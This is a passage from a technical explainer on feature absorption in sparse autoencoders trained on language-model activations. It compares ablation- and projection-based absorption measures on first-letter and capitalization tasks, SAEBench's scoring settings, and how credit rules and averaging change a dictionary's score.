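The test measures only how much an extra latent helps, not what it means. Suppose a main latent never fires wrongly and catches 80 of 100 words, which gives an F1 of 0.89. A second latent that catches one more word raises F1 by less than 0.01, and it would need to catch about five to pass the threshold. An absorbing latent for one ordinary word therefore falls far short, while a latent for all capital Ls passes easily. A latent that absorbed a large group of words could in principle pass too, and would then count as part of a split.

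### Counting absorption

The absorption rate for a letter takes several steps to compute.

1. Collect the main latents, meaning the best single latent for the letter and any others that the splitting test adds.
2. Find the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of the latents that fire. The team uses integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids running the model again for every latent.
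4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the probe's true positives, which are all the test tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 950 S-words, the main latents don't activate on 200 of them, and 60 of those 200 pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is then 60/950, or 6.3%. The other 140 misses lower the main latents' recall but don't count toward the absorption rate.

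The splitting test has to come before the absorption test. If latent 7112 were treated as the only main latent for L, every word with a capital L would count as a miss on which another latent supplies the letter, and an ordinary split would look like a large amount of absorption.

Of the two thresholds in the fourth step, the ablation lead almost entirely determines which latents count as absorbing. With 2,304 dimensions, roughly one random direction in nine would have a similarity above 0.025, and Chanin and colleagues say they use that threshold to save computation by skipping ablations on obviously irrelevant latents. Most absorbing latents they detected had a similarity between 0.05 and 0.15. They expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work as well as 1.0. They also tried a version of $m$ that subtracts the highest wrong logit instead of the average. In layers 0 to 3, this gave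 a curve of almost the same shape, with slightly higher rates.

Chanin and colleagues call the measure conservative because they designed it to prove that absorption exists, so it counts only the most obvious cases. If the letter information is split between two latents, neither may lead by 1.0, and the token is not counted. A token is also not counted if the main latent still fires weakly. The published rates therefore exclude this kind of partial absorption. In an online discussion of the results, Chanin and colleagues reported seeing it in Gemma Scope too, where both latents pointed towards the probe direction and affected the model's spelling.

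The measure also stops working after layer 17. At around layer 18, Gemma-2-2B moves the first-letter information from the word's position to the position where it answers. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position no longer affects the answer, so the measured absorption rate would be zero. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in the later layers. Karvonen and colleagues later replaced ablation with a projection onto the probe direction so that they could score those layers too.

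### Width, sparsity, model and design

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included Gemma Scope and SAEs they trained themselves, with an L1 penalty, on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred even when the main latent had high recall, and the letters affected varied widely between SAEs. They concluded that tuning the width and sparsity can reduce absorption but not eliminate it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has since applied the first-letter task to SAEs for GPT-2 and extended it to families of concepts beyond spelling.

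Zhang and colleagues examined in more detail how the absorption rate varies across SAEs. They ran the first-letter task on 36 SAEs for Gemma, half ReLU and half Top-K, and used the projection-based form of the measure. Averaged over the 26 letters, the absorption rate rose with width and fell with L0. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents, it reached 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. No Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%.

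The table shows five of their dictionaries. Precision and F1 are for the first main latent, averaged over letters. The fourth column gives the probability that this latent fires when a narrower latent for the same letter does. The absorption rates here pool all tokens, so common letters count more.

| Dictionary | Precision | F1 | Main latent fires when a narrower one does | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
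| Top-K, 4k latents, L0 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 4% |
| Top-K, 65k latents, L0 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 41% |
| Top-K, 65k latents, L0 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Top-K, 65k latents, L0 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0% |
| ReLU, 65k latents, L0 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 12% |

When both dictionaries have an L0 of 40, the wider one has ten times the absorption of the narrow one and a much lower F1. Raising the wider dictionary's L0 to 160 nearly eliminates absorption but cuts precision by about half, so F1 only partly recovers. At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears, but the main latent is close to useless. On average, there are nearly nine letters for which it fires on at least half of the tokens starting with that letter.

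A dictionary can also have a low absorption rate because it has no latent for the letter, which leaves little for a more specific latent to absorb. The ReLU dictionaries' absorption rates, averaged over the letters, never exceeded 7.8%. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent encoded the letter on the tokens they missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dictionaries have no latent that represents the letter.

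The Top-K results also qualify the explanation from the toy models, where the main latent's encoder learns to cancel itself on the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that, with K at 20, the main latent's value before the Top-K step was above zero on 85–96% of the tokens where a narrower latent fired and the main latent did not, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. So the encoder had usually detected the letter, and the main latent did not fire because other latents had larger values. With K at 80 or more, the main latent's median rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger K would usually not have let it fire.

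### What the letter latents and their stand-ins respond to

The latents that Zhang and colleagues examined are messier than the example of "short" suggests, both in the general latent for a letter and in its exceptions. The example suggests that the general latent has exceptions for a few words, all of which lie wholly within its category.

For each letter, they took the latent with the fewest firings that still covered at least 70% of the letter's tokens. This latent roughly matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of dictionary and letter. In 55%, it caught nearly all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The extra tokens for B included "getBean" and "listBox", and across letters the extra tokens very often had the letter in second place. These latents fired on 25–90% of tokens with the letter second but not first, and on 3–27% of tokens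 with it in neither place. "The letter near the start" is therefore a better description than "starts with the letter", though still a loose one. Some of the lost precision comes from this mismatch between the researcher's label and what the dictionary represents, which neither splitting nor absorption explains.

The absorbing latents are not simply special cases of the letter. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 of them across 31 dictionaries, and every one fired on some tokens where the main latent did not. In the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the letter. Many respond to a word and its translations, which can start with different letters, as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause" do.

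In the Top-K dictionary with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Of these, 486 were absorbed, 306 of them by a single latent. That latent fires on "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Full absorption here is surprising, because absorption in the toy model weakened once the specific feature occurred without the general one just 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the case as two overlapping concepts, "S near the start" and "st anywhere", with the dictionary using the more specific one where both apply. Chanin and colleagues had found a similar case, in which a latent that fired on "assistance" and weakly on "help" absorbed both A and H.

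Absorption is usually spread across many latents. In the Top-K dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of its absorbed tokens. One reader objected in the online discussion that if a latent fires on every word that starts with E except "elephant", perhaps the latent is fine and its description, "starts with E", needs correcting. Strictly speaking that is right, but the corrected description would have to list dozens of exceptions. Chanin and colleagues replied that absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model computes something. A diagram of how the model spells should need only one latent for E, but it also needs every latent that fires in its place, such as the one for "Europe".

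Absorption does not account for every miss. In the wider Top-K dictionaries with an L0 of 80 or less, it explained 50–71% of the tokens that the main latents missed. Across all 36 dictionaries, it explained only 19% when the main latent was defined as the one that covers at least 70% of the letter. Many of the other missed tokens are not English. The latent for B tends to miss Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the latent for M misses those with the prefix "meN-". The probe still got some of these right, but only 1 of 84 such verbs with "ber-" and 6 of 243 with "meN-" met the criterion for absorption. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to the language model, which represents the first letter of these words only weakly.

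## How can an absorbed case be told apart from missing information?

When the main latents for a letter do not fire on a word, another latent may still supply the letter information, the SAE may have lost that information, or the language model may barely represent it, as with the Indonesian verbs. A probe direction can distinguish these cases for each word.

Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The projection $a \cdot p$ measures how much of the letter direction the activation vector contains. Since the SAE rebuilds the vector by adding up decoder directions, this amount splits exactly into four parts:

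$$a\cdot p \;=\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{main}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)\;+\sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{main}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)\;+\;b_{dec}\cdot p\;+\;e\cdot p$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $e = a - \hat{a}$ is the reconstruction error.

Suppose $a \cdot p$ is 10 on some word, easily enough for the probe to detect the feature, and the main latents contribute nothing. The miss is only apparent if other latents contribute 9 and the error 1, but real if other latents contribute 1 and the error 9. If $a \cdot p$ were close to zero, the miss would come from the language model rather than the dictionary.

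The bias term is the same on every input, so it can't help tell S-words from other words, but it can still add to the total. In a toy experiment in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the first feature, and the decoder bias picked up the direction of the second at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contained that feature.

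### Probing the latents and the reconstruction

The simplest check is to train a linear probe on the activities of all the latents. If it identifies S-words as well as a probe on the activation vector does, the encoder has kept enough information for the task. This doesn't show that the dictionary represents letters, though. A dictionary with one latent per word and nothing about spelling would also pass, because the probe could give a positive weight to "short", "snake" and every other S-word in its training set.

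Testing the probe on words it has not seen prevents this error but creates the opposite one, in which an absorbed case looks like missing information. If "short" is in the test set, a latent that fires only on "short" never fired during the probe's training, so it gets no weight. The probe then misses "short" even if the latent's decoder direction carries the information about the letter.

Good probing scores are also weak evidence that training found the right directions. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, who froze an SAE's encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random starting point, and trained everything else. With a probe on one latent, these restricted dictionaries scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The gap was somewhat wider with five latents.

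A better check is to apply the original probe, without retraining, to the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. The reconstruction is the decoder's output, so it includes the S direction that the "short" latent adds. If the probe still works, the dictionary as a whole encodes the letter for that word, although this check doesn't identify which latents are responsible.

If the probe fails on the reconstruction, the result is harder to interpret. The L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, as Shi and colleagues note, so the reconstruction can contain most of the letter direction and still fall short of the probe's threshold. Retraining the probe on reconstructions would correct for this, but the new probe might learn a different direction, so its success would not show that the original one survived. Measuring $e \cdot p$ is more informative because it shows how much of the letter direction ended up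 in the error. Engels and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, used a linear formula to predict part of the error vector from the activation vector, which shows that the error is not just noise. Their average R² was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary.

### Tracing the direction to particular latents

To find out which latents supply the letter, Chanin and colleagues describe a version of their absorption measure that replaces ablation with projection. For each latent $l$ that fires, it computes the share of the activation's projection that this latent contributes:

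$$r_l = \frac{f_l\,(d_l\cdot p)}{a\cdot p}$$

In the simplest form, a latent counts as absorbing if $r_l$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_c$. Two changes make the measure more flexible. To allow several absorbing latents, it adds up the $N$ largest shares from outside the main set and compares the total with the threshold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{l_n} > \tau_c$$

To allow the main latents to fire weakly, it requires only that their combined share stay at or below a second threshold:

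$$\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{main}} r_m \le \tau_m$$

Setting $\tau_m = 0$ restores the original requirement that the main latents be fully off.

This version works at every layer, runs faster than ablation, and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model answer in one token. Chanin and colleagues still used ablation for their main results because it gives more certain proof. They also saw no principled way to choose the number of absorbing latents. They think counting partial absorption gives a better estimate of overall absorption, while the strict version is better for judging whether a latent works as a classifier.

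The toy SAE with varying feature strengths shows the difference. If the probe direction is exactly that of feature 0, and the absorbing latent always supplies 0.78 of it, the four sample inputs come out as follows:

| Strength of feature 0 | Main latent supplies | Absorbing latent supplies | Share from the absorbing latent | Main latent fully off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | no |
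| 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 | no |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.87 | no |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.00 | yes |

The strict version finds one absorbed input, although the second latent does most of the work on three of them.

Projection can mislead because latents overlap with the probe direction by chance. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe but mattered because it fired strongly. An unrelated latent with a chance similarity of 0.02 would need to fire about 30 times as strongly as the main latent to contribute as much. A single latent will rarely fire that strongly, but dozens of small overlaps can add up.

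A matching decoder direction is not enough evidence on its own, because the latent may never fire when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal on 22 features whose directions the dictionary had recovered with a similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

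The method also assumes that the variable corresponds to one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that some variables need several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, for instance, the names of the months lie on a ring in calendar order. A projection onto one line would give a large value for some months and a small or negative one for others, even if the dictionary represented all twelve equally well.

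### SAEBench's absorption score and fraction

SAEBench uses a projection-based measure on the first-letter task. Karvonen and colleagues had inspected SAEs by hand and found that in some, most cases of absorption had a weakly firing main latent, several absorbing latents, or both. The ablation measure would ignore these cases.

Their procedure first finds the main latents with k-sparse probes, as in the original study. It then treats a test word as a case of absorption if it meets three conditions:

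1. The probe on the activation vector classifies the word correctly.
2. The main latents together contribute less than $a \cdot p$.
3. The other latents with a positive contribution supply at least a share $\tau_{pa}$ of $a \cdot p$.

Write $M$ for the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ for that of the absorbing latents. The word's absorption score is then

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

Words that fail a condition get a score of 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly, and the published charts show 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.

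The settings in the appendix are permissive:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in F1 that counts as a split | 0.03 | same as in the original study |
| Largest k in the splitting test | 10 | the original study went up to 15 |
| Minimum share from absorbing latents, $\tau_{pa}$ | 0 | any positive amount is enough |
| Minimum cosine similarity with the probe | −1 | excludes nothing |
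| Maximum number of absorbing latents | size of the dictionary | no limit |

With these values, every latent outside the main set with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. Three invented words illustrate the effect on the score. For each, $a \cdot p$ is 10 and the bias contributes nothing.

| What happened | Main latents | Other latents, positive | Other latents, negative | Error | Score |
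|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another latent took over | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The SAE dropped the letter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| The main latent did its job | 9.8 | 3 | −2.8 | 0 | 0.23 |

The second word is a true miss, yet it gets the highest possible absorption score. The formula divides by what the latents supply rather than what the activation contains, so losing nine tenths of the letter direction doesn't affect the score. The third word's score comes from chance overlaps. Its small positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, but the score includes only the positive ones. A high score under these settings therefore doesn't by itself establish that the dictionary still represents the letter. Raising $\tau_{pa}$ to, for example, 0.4 would remove both false alarms and keep the real case.

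SAEBench reports absorption in two forms with easily confused names. The graded quantity above matches what *Feature Hedging* calls the "absorption fraction", which includes partial absorption. The stricter "full absorption" score counts only words on which the main latents fail and another latent takes their place. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* says the main latents must be below 10⁻⁸, effectively off, and the strongest other latent must supply at least 40% of the activation's projection and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe.

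The full score is much better suited to separating absorption from missing information. It would correctly accept the first word in the table if one latent supplied most of the 9, and it would reject the other two. But it would also reject a word on which three latents supplied 30% each, even though the information about that word's letter is not missing.

### Removing the suspected latent

Ablation tests whether the model uses the information, as it did with the S component of the "short" latent, and no projection can test this. A large effect that depends on the probe direction is therefore strong evidence of absorption, but a lack of effect is much weaker evidence against it, because the dictionary can still represent the letter when ablation changes little. The model may already have moved the information to another position, as Gemma-2-2B does with first letters at around layer 18. It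 may have another way to work out the answer. Or several latents may share the information, so that removing any one of them has little effect.

### The two measures disagree on capital letters

Almost all the evidence on absorption in language models comes from spelling. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), Jakub Dvořák, an independent researcher, applied both measures to a different kind of property. Dvořák first reproduced first-letter absorption on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The curve for the last letter of a word was similar in shape and size.

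He then tested for absorption of the feature that marks a word as capitalized. His projection measure flags a word when a single latent outside the main set dominates the contributions to the probe direction, with a required dominance ratio of 3. It flagged about 16 of 130 words (12%), compared with 3% when random directions replaced the probe direction. The ablation measure flagged none of the 727 candidate words on Gemma-2-2B or the 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B.

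Dvořák checked several ordinary explanations for the zero. Gemma-2-9B answers the capitalization question correctly 91% of the time, so it can do the task. The ablation measure gave a rate of 0.045 for spelling at the same layer and L0, so it works there. He also lowered the model's spelling accuracy to about 90% by changing the number of solved examples in the prompt and by corrupting them, and ablation still found absorption at a rate of 0.017 to 0.035. If the spelling and capitalization rates use the same denominator, a rate of 0.017 should produce four or five hits in 273 words, so chance is unlikely to explain the zero.

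The projection result is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 0.077 to 0.191 for the probe direction and 0.014 to 0.081 for random directions. The same measure gave 0.53 on spelling. Dvořák calls the capitalization signal marginal and says that all the effects are close to the floor. Only one property had enough data, since the others, such as common suffixes and words entirely in capitals, had 9 to 33 words each. All the SAEs come from one collection for one family of models, and he does not yet have an example of a practical task in which trusting the projection measure would cause harm.

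He thinks the projection measure overcounts absorption. Capitalization is common and correlates with many other properties, so a dictionary with 16,000 latents may spread it across several latents, which he connects to feature hedging. One of these may then happen to contribute more than the rest without being a substitute that the model relies on.

The results also fit the reading that ablation detects only what the prompt makes the model use. Dvořák's data give this some support. As the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection rate stayed at around 0.60. The SAE did not change, so the rise in the ablation rate must come from the model's behaviour on the task.

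His controls don't fully rule this out for capitalization. The check at the same layer shows that the model still reads spelling from the word's position there, but it may fetch information about capitals at an earlier layer. Ablation also requires one latent to stand out, so it would give zero if the model used several latents together, which is roughly what Dvořák suspects the dictionary contains. Removing the capitalization direction from all the firing latents at once would help settle the question. A large effect would mean that the model uses the information in the latents and that ablating them one at a time fails to show it.

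The zero is less useful than it seems for telling an apparent miss from a true one, because the latents can carry a property that the model doesn't use on a given prompt. It does count against calling these words absorbed in the full sense of the "short" example. The result also comes from a stricter projection measure than SAEBench's graded score, which has no dominance requirement. If capitalization is spread over many latents, the graded score would probably be higher than 0.12.

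### Hand-set thresholds and unknown false positives

Shi and colleagues criticise the original absorption rates because they depend on three hand-set thresholds and come with no estimate of false positives. They add that the rates measure agreement with a probe trained on labels, and that this probe may differ from the units the model uses.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they say that a range of values around each gives similar results. That reasonably answers the worry that a slightly different threshold would have changed the findings. It doesn't address the concern about false positives, because a count that stays the same across many thresholds can still include the same mistakes.

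Estimating false positives requires cases where absorption is known to be absent. Dvořák's random directions are a step towards this. They suggest that chance could account for about a quarter of the words flagged for capitalization, but for very little of the 0.53 on spelling if the chance rate there is similar. Synthetic data would allow a more direct estimate, since the experimenter knows which features each input contains and can see which latents absorbed them.

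Little is also known about how much absorption scores vary from run to run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated six of SAEBench's evaluations five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On SAEBench's standard one-latent probing test, two SAEs had to differ by about 0.035 in accuracy before a single run of each could reliably separate them. The audit left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure and is not meant to measure general quality. That is a reasonable limit for an audit, but researchers use absorption scores to compare designs, and small differences are hard to interpret without a similar estimate of run-to-run variation.

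### Looking for absorption without labels

All of these tests need a labelled variable. First letters are easy to label, but nobody can list in advance every concept a model might represent, and the tests would miss absorbed exceptions to any unlisted concept.

One idea is to look for absorption in the SAE's weights. In the toy model, the main latent's encoder learns to cancel its response to the exceptions, while its decoder direction stays free of them. If the exceptions' directions are at right angles and the latent no longer fires at all on $n$ of them, the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. This is 0.71 for one exception and 0.33 for eight. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry could be used to detect absorption, but they warn that an encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons. The Top-K dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues studied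 pose a further problem, because the main latent's encoder usually did detect the letter, but other latents activated more strongly and were kept instead.

Asymmetry between a latent's encoder and decoder can help separate absorption from hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that when a dictionary is too narrow, a latent mixes a feature that lacks its own latent into both its encoder and its decoder. In a toy SAE with one latent and two hierarchical features, the specific feature's share was about a quarter of the general one's in both. To test for this mixing without labels, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. Absorption should leave the main latent's decoder direction unchanged, so they attributed any movement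 beyond chance to hedging. In Gemma-2-2B, they found some hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more in the narrow dictionaries. The test measures only hedging, so it can rule out one rival explanation for a low score but can't find absorbed cases.

Another idea is to compare the latents' effects. A main latent and its absorbing latent both influence how the model represents the first letter, but they never fire on the same token. One team searched for such pairs in Gemma-2-2B. They switched off latents in one SAE, recorded how the latents of a later SAE responded, and looked for pairs with similar effects that had not fired together in about a million prompts.

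The method didn't work well. Absorption should have produced a separate group of pairs with very similar effects, but no such group appeared, and the team could find plausible cases of absorption at both ends of the similarity range. Some pairs seemed unrelated, and others did fire together once the team wrote a suitable prompt. Latents for single tokens also caused false alarms, since latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects but never fire on the same token. The two latents for lowercase and capital L also have similar effects and never fire on the same token, so the method can't distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting. It would also fail if the later SAE had absorbed the same feature in the same way, because no single latent there would respond to both members of the pair.

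Chanin and colleagues are more hopeful about meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into parts. A clue like the spelling component in the latent for "Rugby" could identify a possible absorbing latent without labels. A researcher would still have to find the general latent for R and check whether it fails to activate on "Rugby".

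## What does the same dictionary score under different credit rules?

A dictionary's score on a variable depends on both which latents carry the variable and which credit rule researchers choose. In the invented examples below, changing only the credit rule moves one dictionary's score from 0.02 to 1.00.

### Four ways to give credit

Write $y_a$ for the true yes/no values of variable $a$ on the test inputs, and $z_l$ for the yes/no firings of latent $l$ on the same inputs. The simplest rule gives each variable the score of its best single latent:

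$$\max_l F_1(y_a, z_l)$$

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applies this rule to models trained on board games, where the variables are properties of the board. It calls the average over all properties "coverage". A latent counts as firing when it exceeds a threshold. The paper tries ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 and keeps the one with the best coverage. The best threshold is usually 0.2 or lower.

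Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, call the rule of choosing the best latent for each variable "one-to-one matching", but they point out that the same latent can be chosen for several variables.

A strict one-to-one rule forbids such reuse. Its usual form ignores firings and compares directions, with a score called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it for any two sets of directions. For $L$ latents with decoder directions $d_l$ and $N$ true features with directions $g_i$, it is

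$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\;\max_{M}\sum_{(l,i)\in M} |\cos(d_l, g_i)|$$

Here $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of latents with features that includes every member of the smaller set. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

Suppose features A and B are at right angles. Latent 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with A and 0.60 with B, and latent 2 has 0.60 with A and 0.05 with B. Taking the closest match first pairs latent 1 with A and leaves latent 2 for B, for an average similarity of 0.40. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A, for an average of 0.60. If latent 1 could count for both features, the average would be 0.68.

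The ban on reuse often matters less than this example suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares the latents of SAEs trained from different random starting points. Letting each latent take its best match gave only slightly higher average similarity than Hungarian matching, and the difference came from latents whose best match was already paired with another latent.

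MCC refers to more than one scoring rule. According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed the measure in 2016 to test how well a method recovers hidden source signals. Their version correlates the signals' values, not directions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also correlates values, but it takes the best latent for each concept and allows several concepts to share a latent. Its MCC is therefore the best-single-latent rule with correlation in place of F1, and its scores can't be compared with an MCC computed from decoder directions.

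The other two rules score several latents as a group. One of them, the growing coalition, is based on the splitting test from the spelling studies. It starts with the best single latent, keeps adding others as long as each one raises F1 by at least 0.03, and uses the F1 of the resulting group as the score.

An unlimited coalition has no minimum gain:

$$\max_{C}\; F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l\in C} z_l\Big)$$

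The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or", so the coalition $C$ predicts yes whenever any of its latents fires. A large dictionary has too many possible coalitions to try them all. Klotz and colleagues approximate the best coalition for image attributes with a form of matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time until F1 stops rising. The board-game researchers instead include every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 on a set of training games.

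### Averaging over variables or over latents

To compare dictionaries, researchers also have to turn many scores into one. Coverage averages over the $A$ variables, while SynthSAEBench averages over the $L$ latents:

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a} \max_l F_1(y_a, z_l) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} F_1(y_{a(l)}, z_l)$$

In the formula on the right, $a(l)$ is the variable whose direction is closest to latent $l$'s decoder direction.

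A feature that no latent tracks gets a low score, which lowers the average over features, but the average over latents leaves that feature out. For example, a dictionary with five latents that perfectly recover five of 20 features and never fire on the others scores 0.25 when averaged over features and 1.00 when averaged over latents.

In SynthSAEBench, the dictionary has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so at least 12,288 features never enter the average. The average is a reasonable way to judge its latents, since a dictionary this narrow could never give every feature its own latent, but it can't show how much the dictionary has missed. The benchmark separately reports the share of latents that have a best-matching feature of their own, which reveals duplicates but doesn't measure the features left over either.

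MCC has the same flaw, because it divides by the smaller of the two numbers. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* with hand-built representations, using the older version of MCC that correlates values. The representations kept some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the rest. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor was left. But when a regression had to predict all ten factors, the variance it explained fell roughly in line with the share of factors kept.

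They then spread each factor over several numbers, such as its sine and cosine. Together the numbers determined the factor completely, but no single one did. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two numbers per factor to about 0.65 with ten. So MCC penalises a representation that divides its information among several units, and it can give a perfect score to one that has lost most of its information.

The matching step also raises scores by chance. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the representation had half as many dimensions as there were samples, because the algorithm could pick the best of many accidental correlations. Decoder cosines don't depend on the number of samples, but chance raises them too. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest feature, so an MCC of 0.15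 would not be evidence of learning.

Some studies pool all predictions before computing F1, which gives common variables more weight. Suppose a test set has 900 words that start with S and 100 that start with Z, and a dictionary catches every S-word and no Z-word, with no false positives. The average F1 over the two letters is 0.50. The pooled F1 is 0.95, since the dictionary catches 900 of the 1,000 words.

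Shi and colleagues report that the best chess dictionaries score 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction, which lets any high-precision latent predict a property. Part of this gap may come from how each measure averages its scores rather than from combining latents. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which uses both measures on a model trained on Othello, warns that they are different tasks. Coverage scores each property by its best latent and averages over properties, while reconstruction in that study uses all the labelled latents at once and pools F1 over the squares of the board.

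### Three dictionaries for the letter L

An invented example avoids these complications. The test set contains 1,000 words that start with L, in lower or upper case, and many words that don't. The latents fire only on words that start with L, so precision is always 1 and F1 is $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is recall.

Dictionary 1 has ten latents for these words. One fires on 540 lower-case words and one on 380 upper-case words. The other eight are word-specific and cover the remaining 80 words, with each firing on ten entries made up of one word and its variants. Dictionary 2 is the same but lacks the eight word-specific latents, and none of its other latents represent the first letter of those 80 words. Dictionary 3 has 100 latents that fire on ten L-words each, with no overlap.

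| Rule | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 | Dictionary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Coalition with the 0.03 rule | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited coalition | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average over latents | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.99 |

In Dictionaries 1 and 2, the best single latent is the lower-case one. Its recall is 0.54, so its F1 is 1.08/1.54, or 0.70. Adding the upper-case latent raises recall to 0.92 and F1 to 0.96. In Dictionary 1, a word-specific latent would then add ten more words but raise F1 by only about 0.005, so the 0.03 rule stops at the pair. The unlimited coalition includes all ten latents and reaches an F1 of 1.00.

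The absorption rates here use the original ablation measure, assuming that the probe classifies all 1,000 words correctly and that the word-specific latents pass the ablation test. In Dictionary 1, the two main latents do not fire on 80 words and other latents supply the letter information, so the rate is 80/1,000, or 0.08. In Dictionary 2, the main latents do not fire on the same 80 words, but no other latents supply the letter information, so none of the words count as absorbed and the rate is 0.

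The absorption measure therefore gives a better score to Dictionary 2, which lost information. In both dictionaries, the main pair of latents misses 8% of the words. Dictionary 1 contains everything in Dictionary 2 plus eight latents that stand in for the main ones on all of those words, so its misses are only apparent, while those in Dictionary 2 are real. The measure works as designed, because it counts these substitutions and Dictionary 2 has none. But it would be a mistake to treat a low absorption rate as a sign of a better dictionary without checking recall.

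SAEBench's graded absorption score, with its permissive default settings, would probably rate the two dictionaries about equally on these 80 words.

The average over latents is also higher for Dictionary 2, but for a different reason. The table uses first letters as the only reference variables, so every latent here counts towards L. Each of the eight word-specific latents has an F1 of 0.02 and pulls the average down. This result depends heavily on which variables the researcher lists. If the list also included the individual words, the same latents could score 1.00 on their own words and raise the average.

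The result for dictionary 3 depends heavily on the minimum gain. Its first latent has an F1 of 0.02, and adding a second raises this by 0.019. That gain is below the minimum of 0.03, so the coalition stops at one latent, although all 100 together identify every word without error. The absorption measure then treats that one latent as the main latent. If the others all carry the L direction and pass the ablation test, it counts 990 words as absorbed, even though the dictionary has split the letter into 100 parts and has no general latent with exceptions.

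A small change to Dictionary 3 produces a very different score. When precision is 1, a latent that raises recall from $r$ to $r'$ raises F1 by

$$\frac{2(r'-r)}{(1+r)(1+r')}$$

With 50 latents of 20 words each, the second latent adds 0.038 and passes the test. The coalition grows to eight latents, with an F1 of 0.28. The dictionary still covers the same words with the same precision, but its score is 14 times as high.

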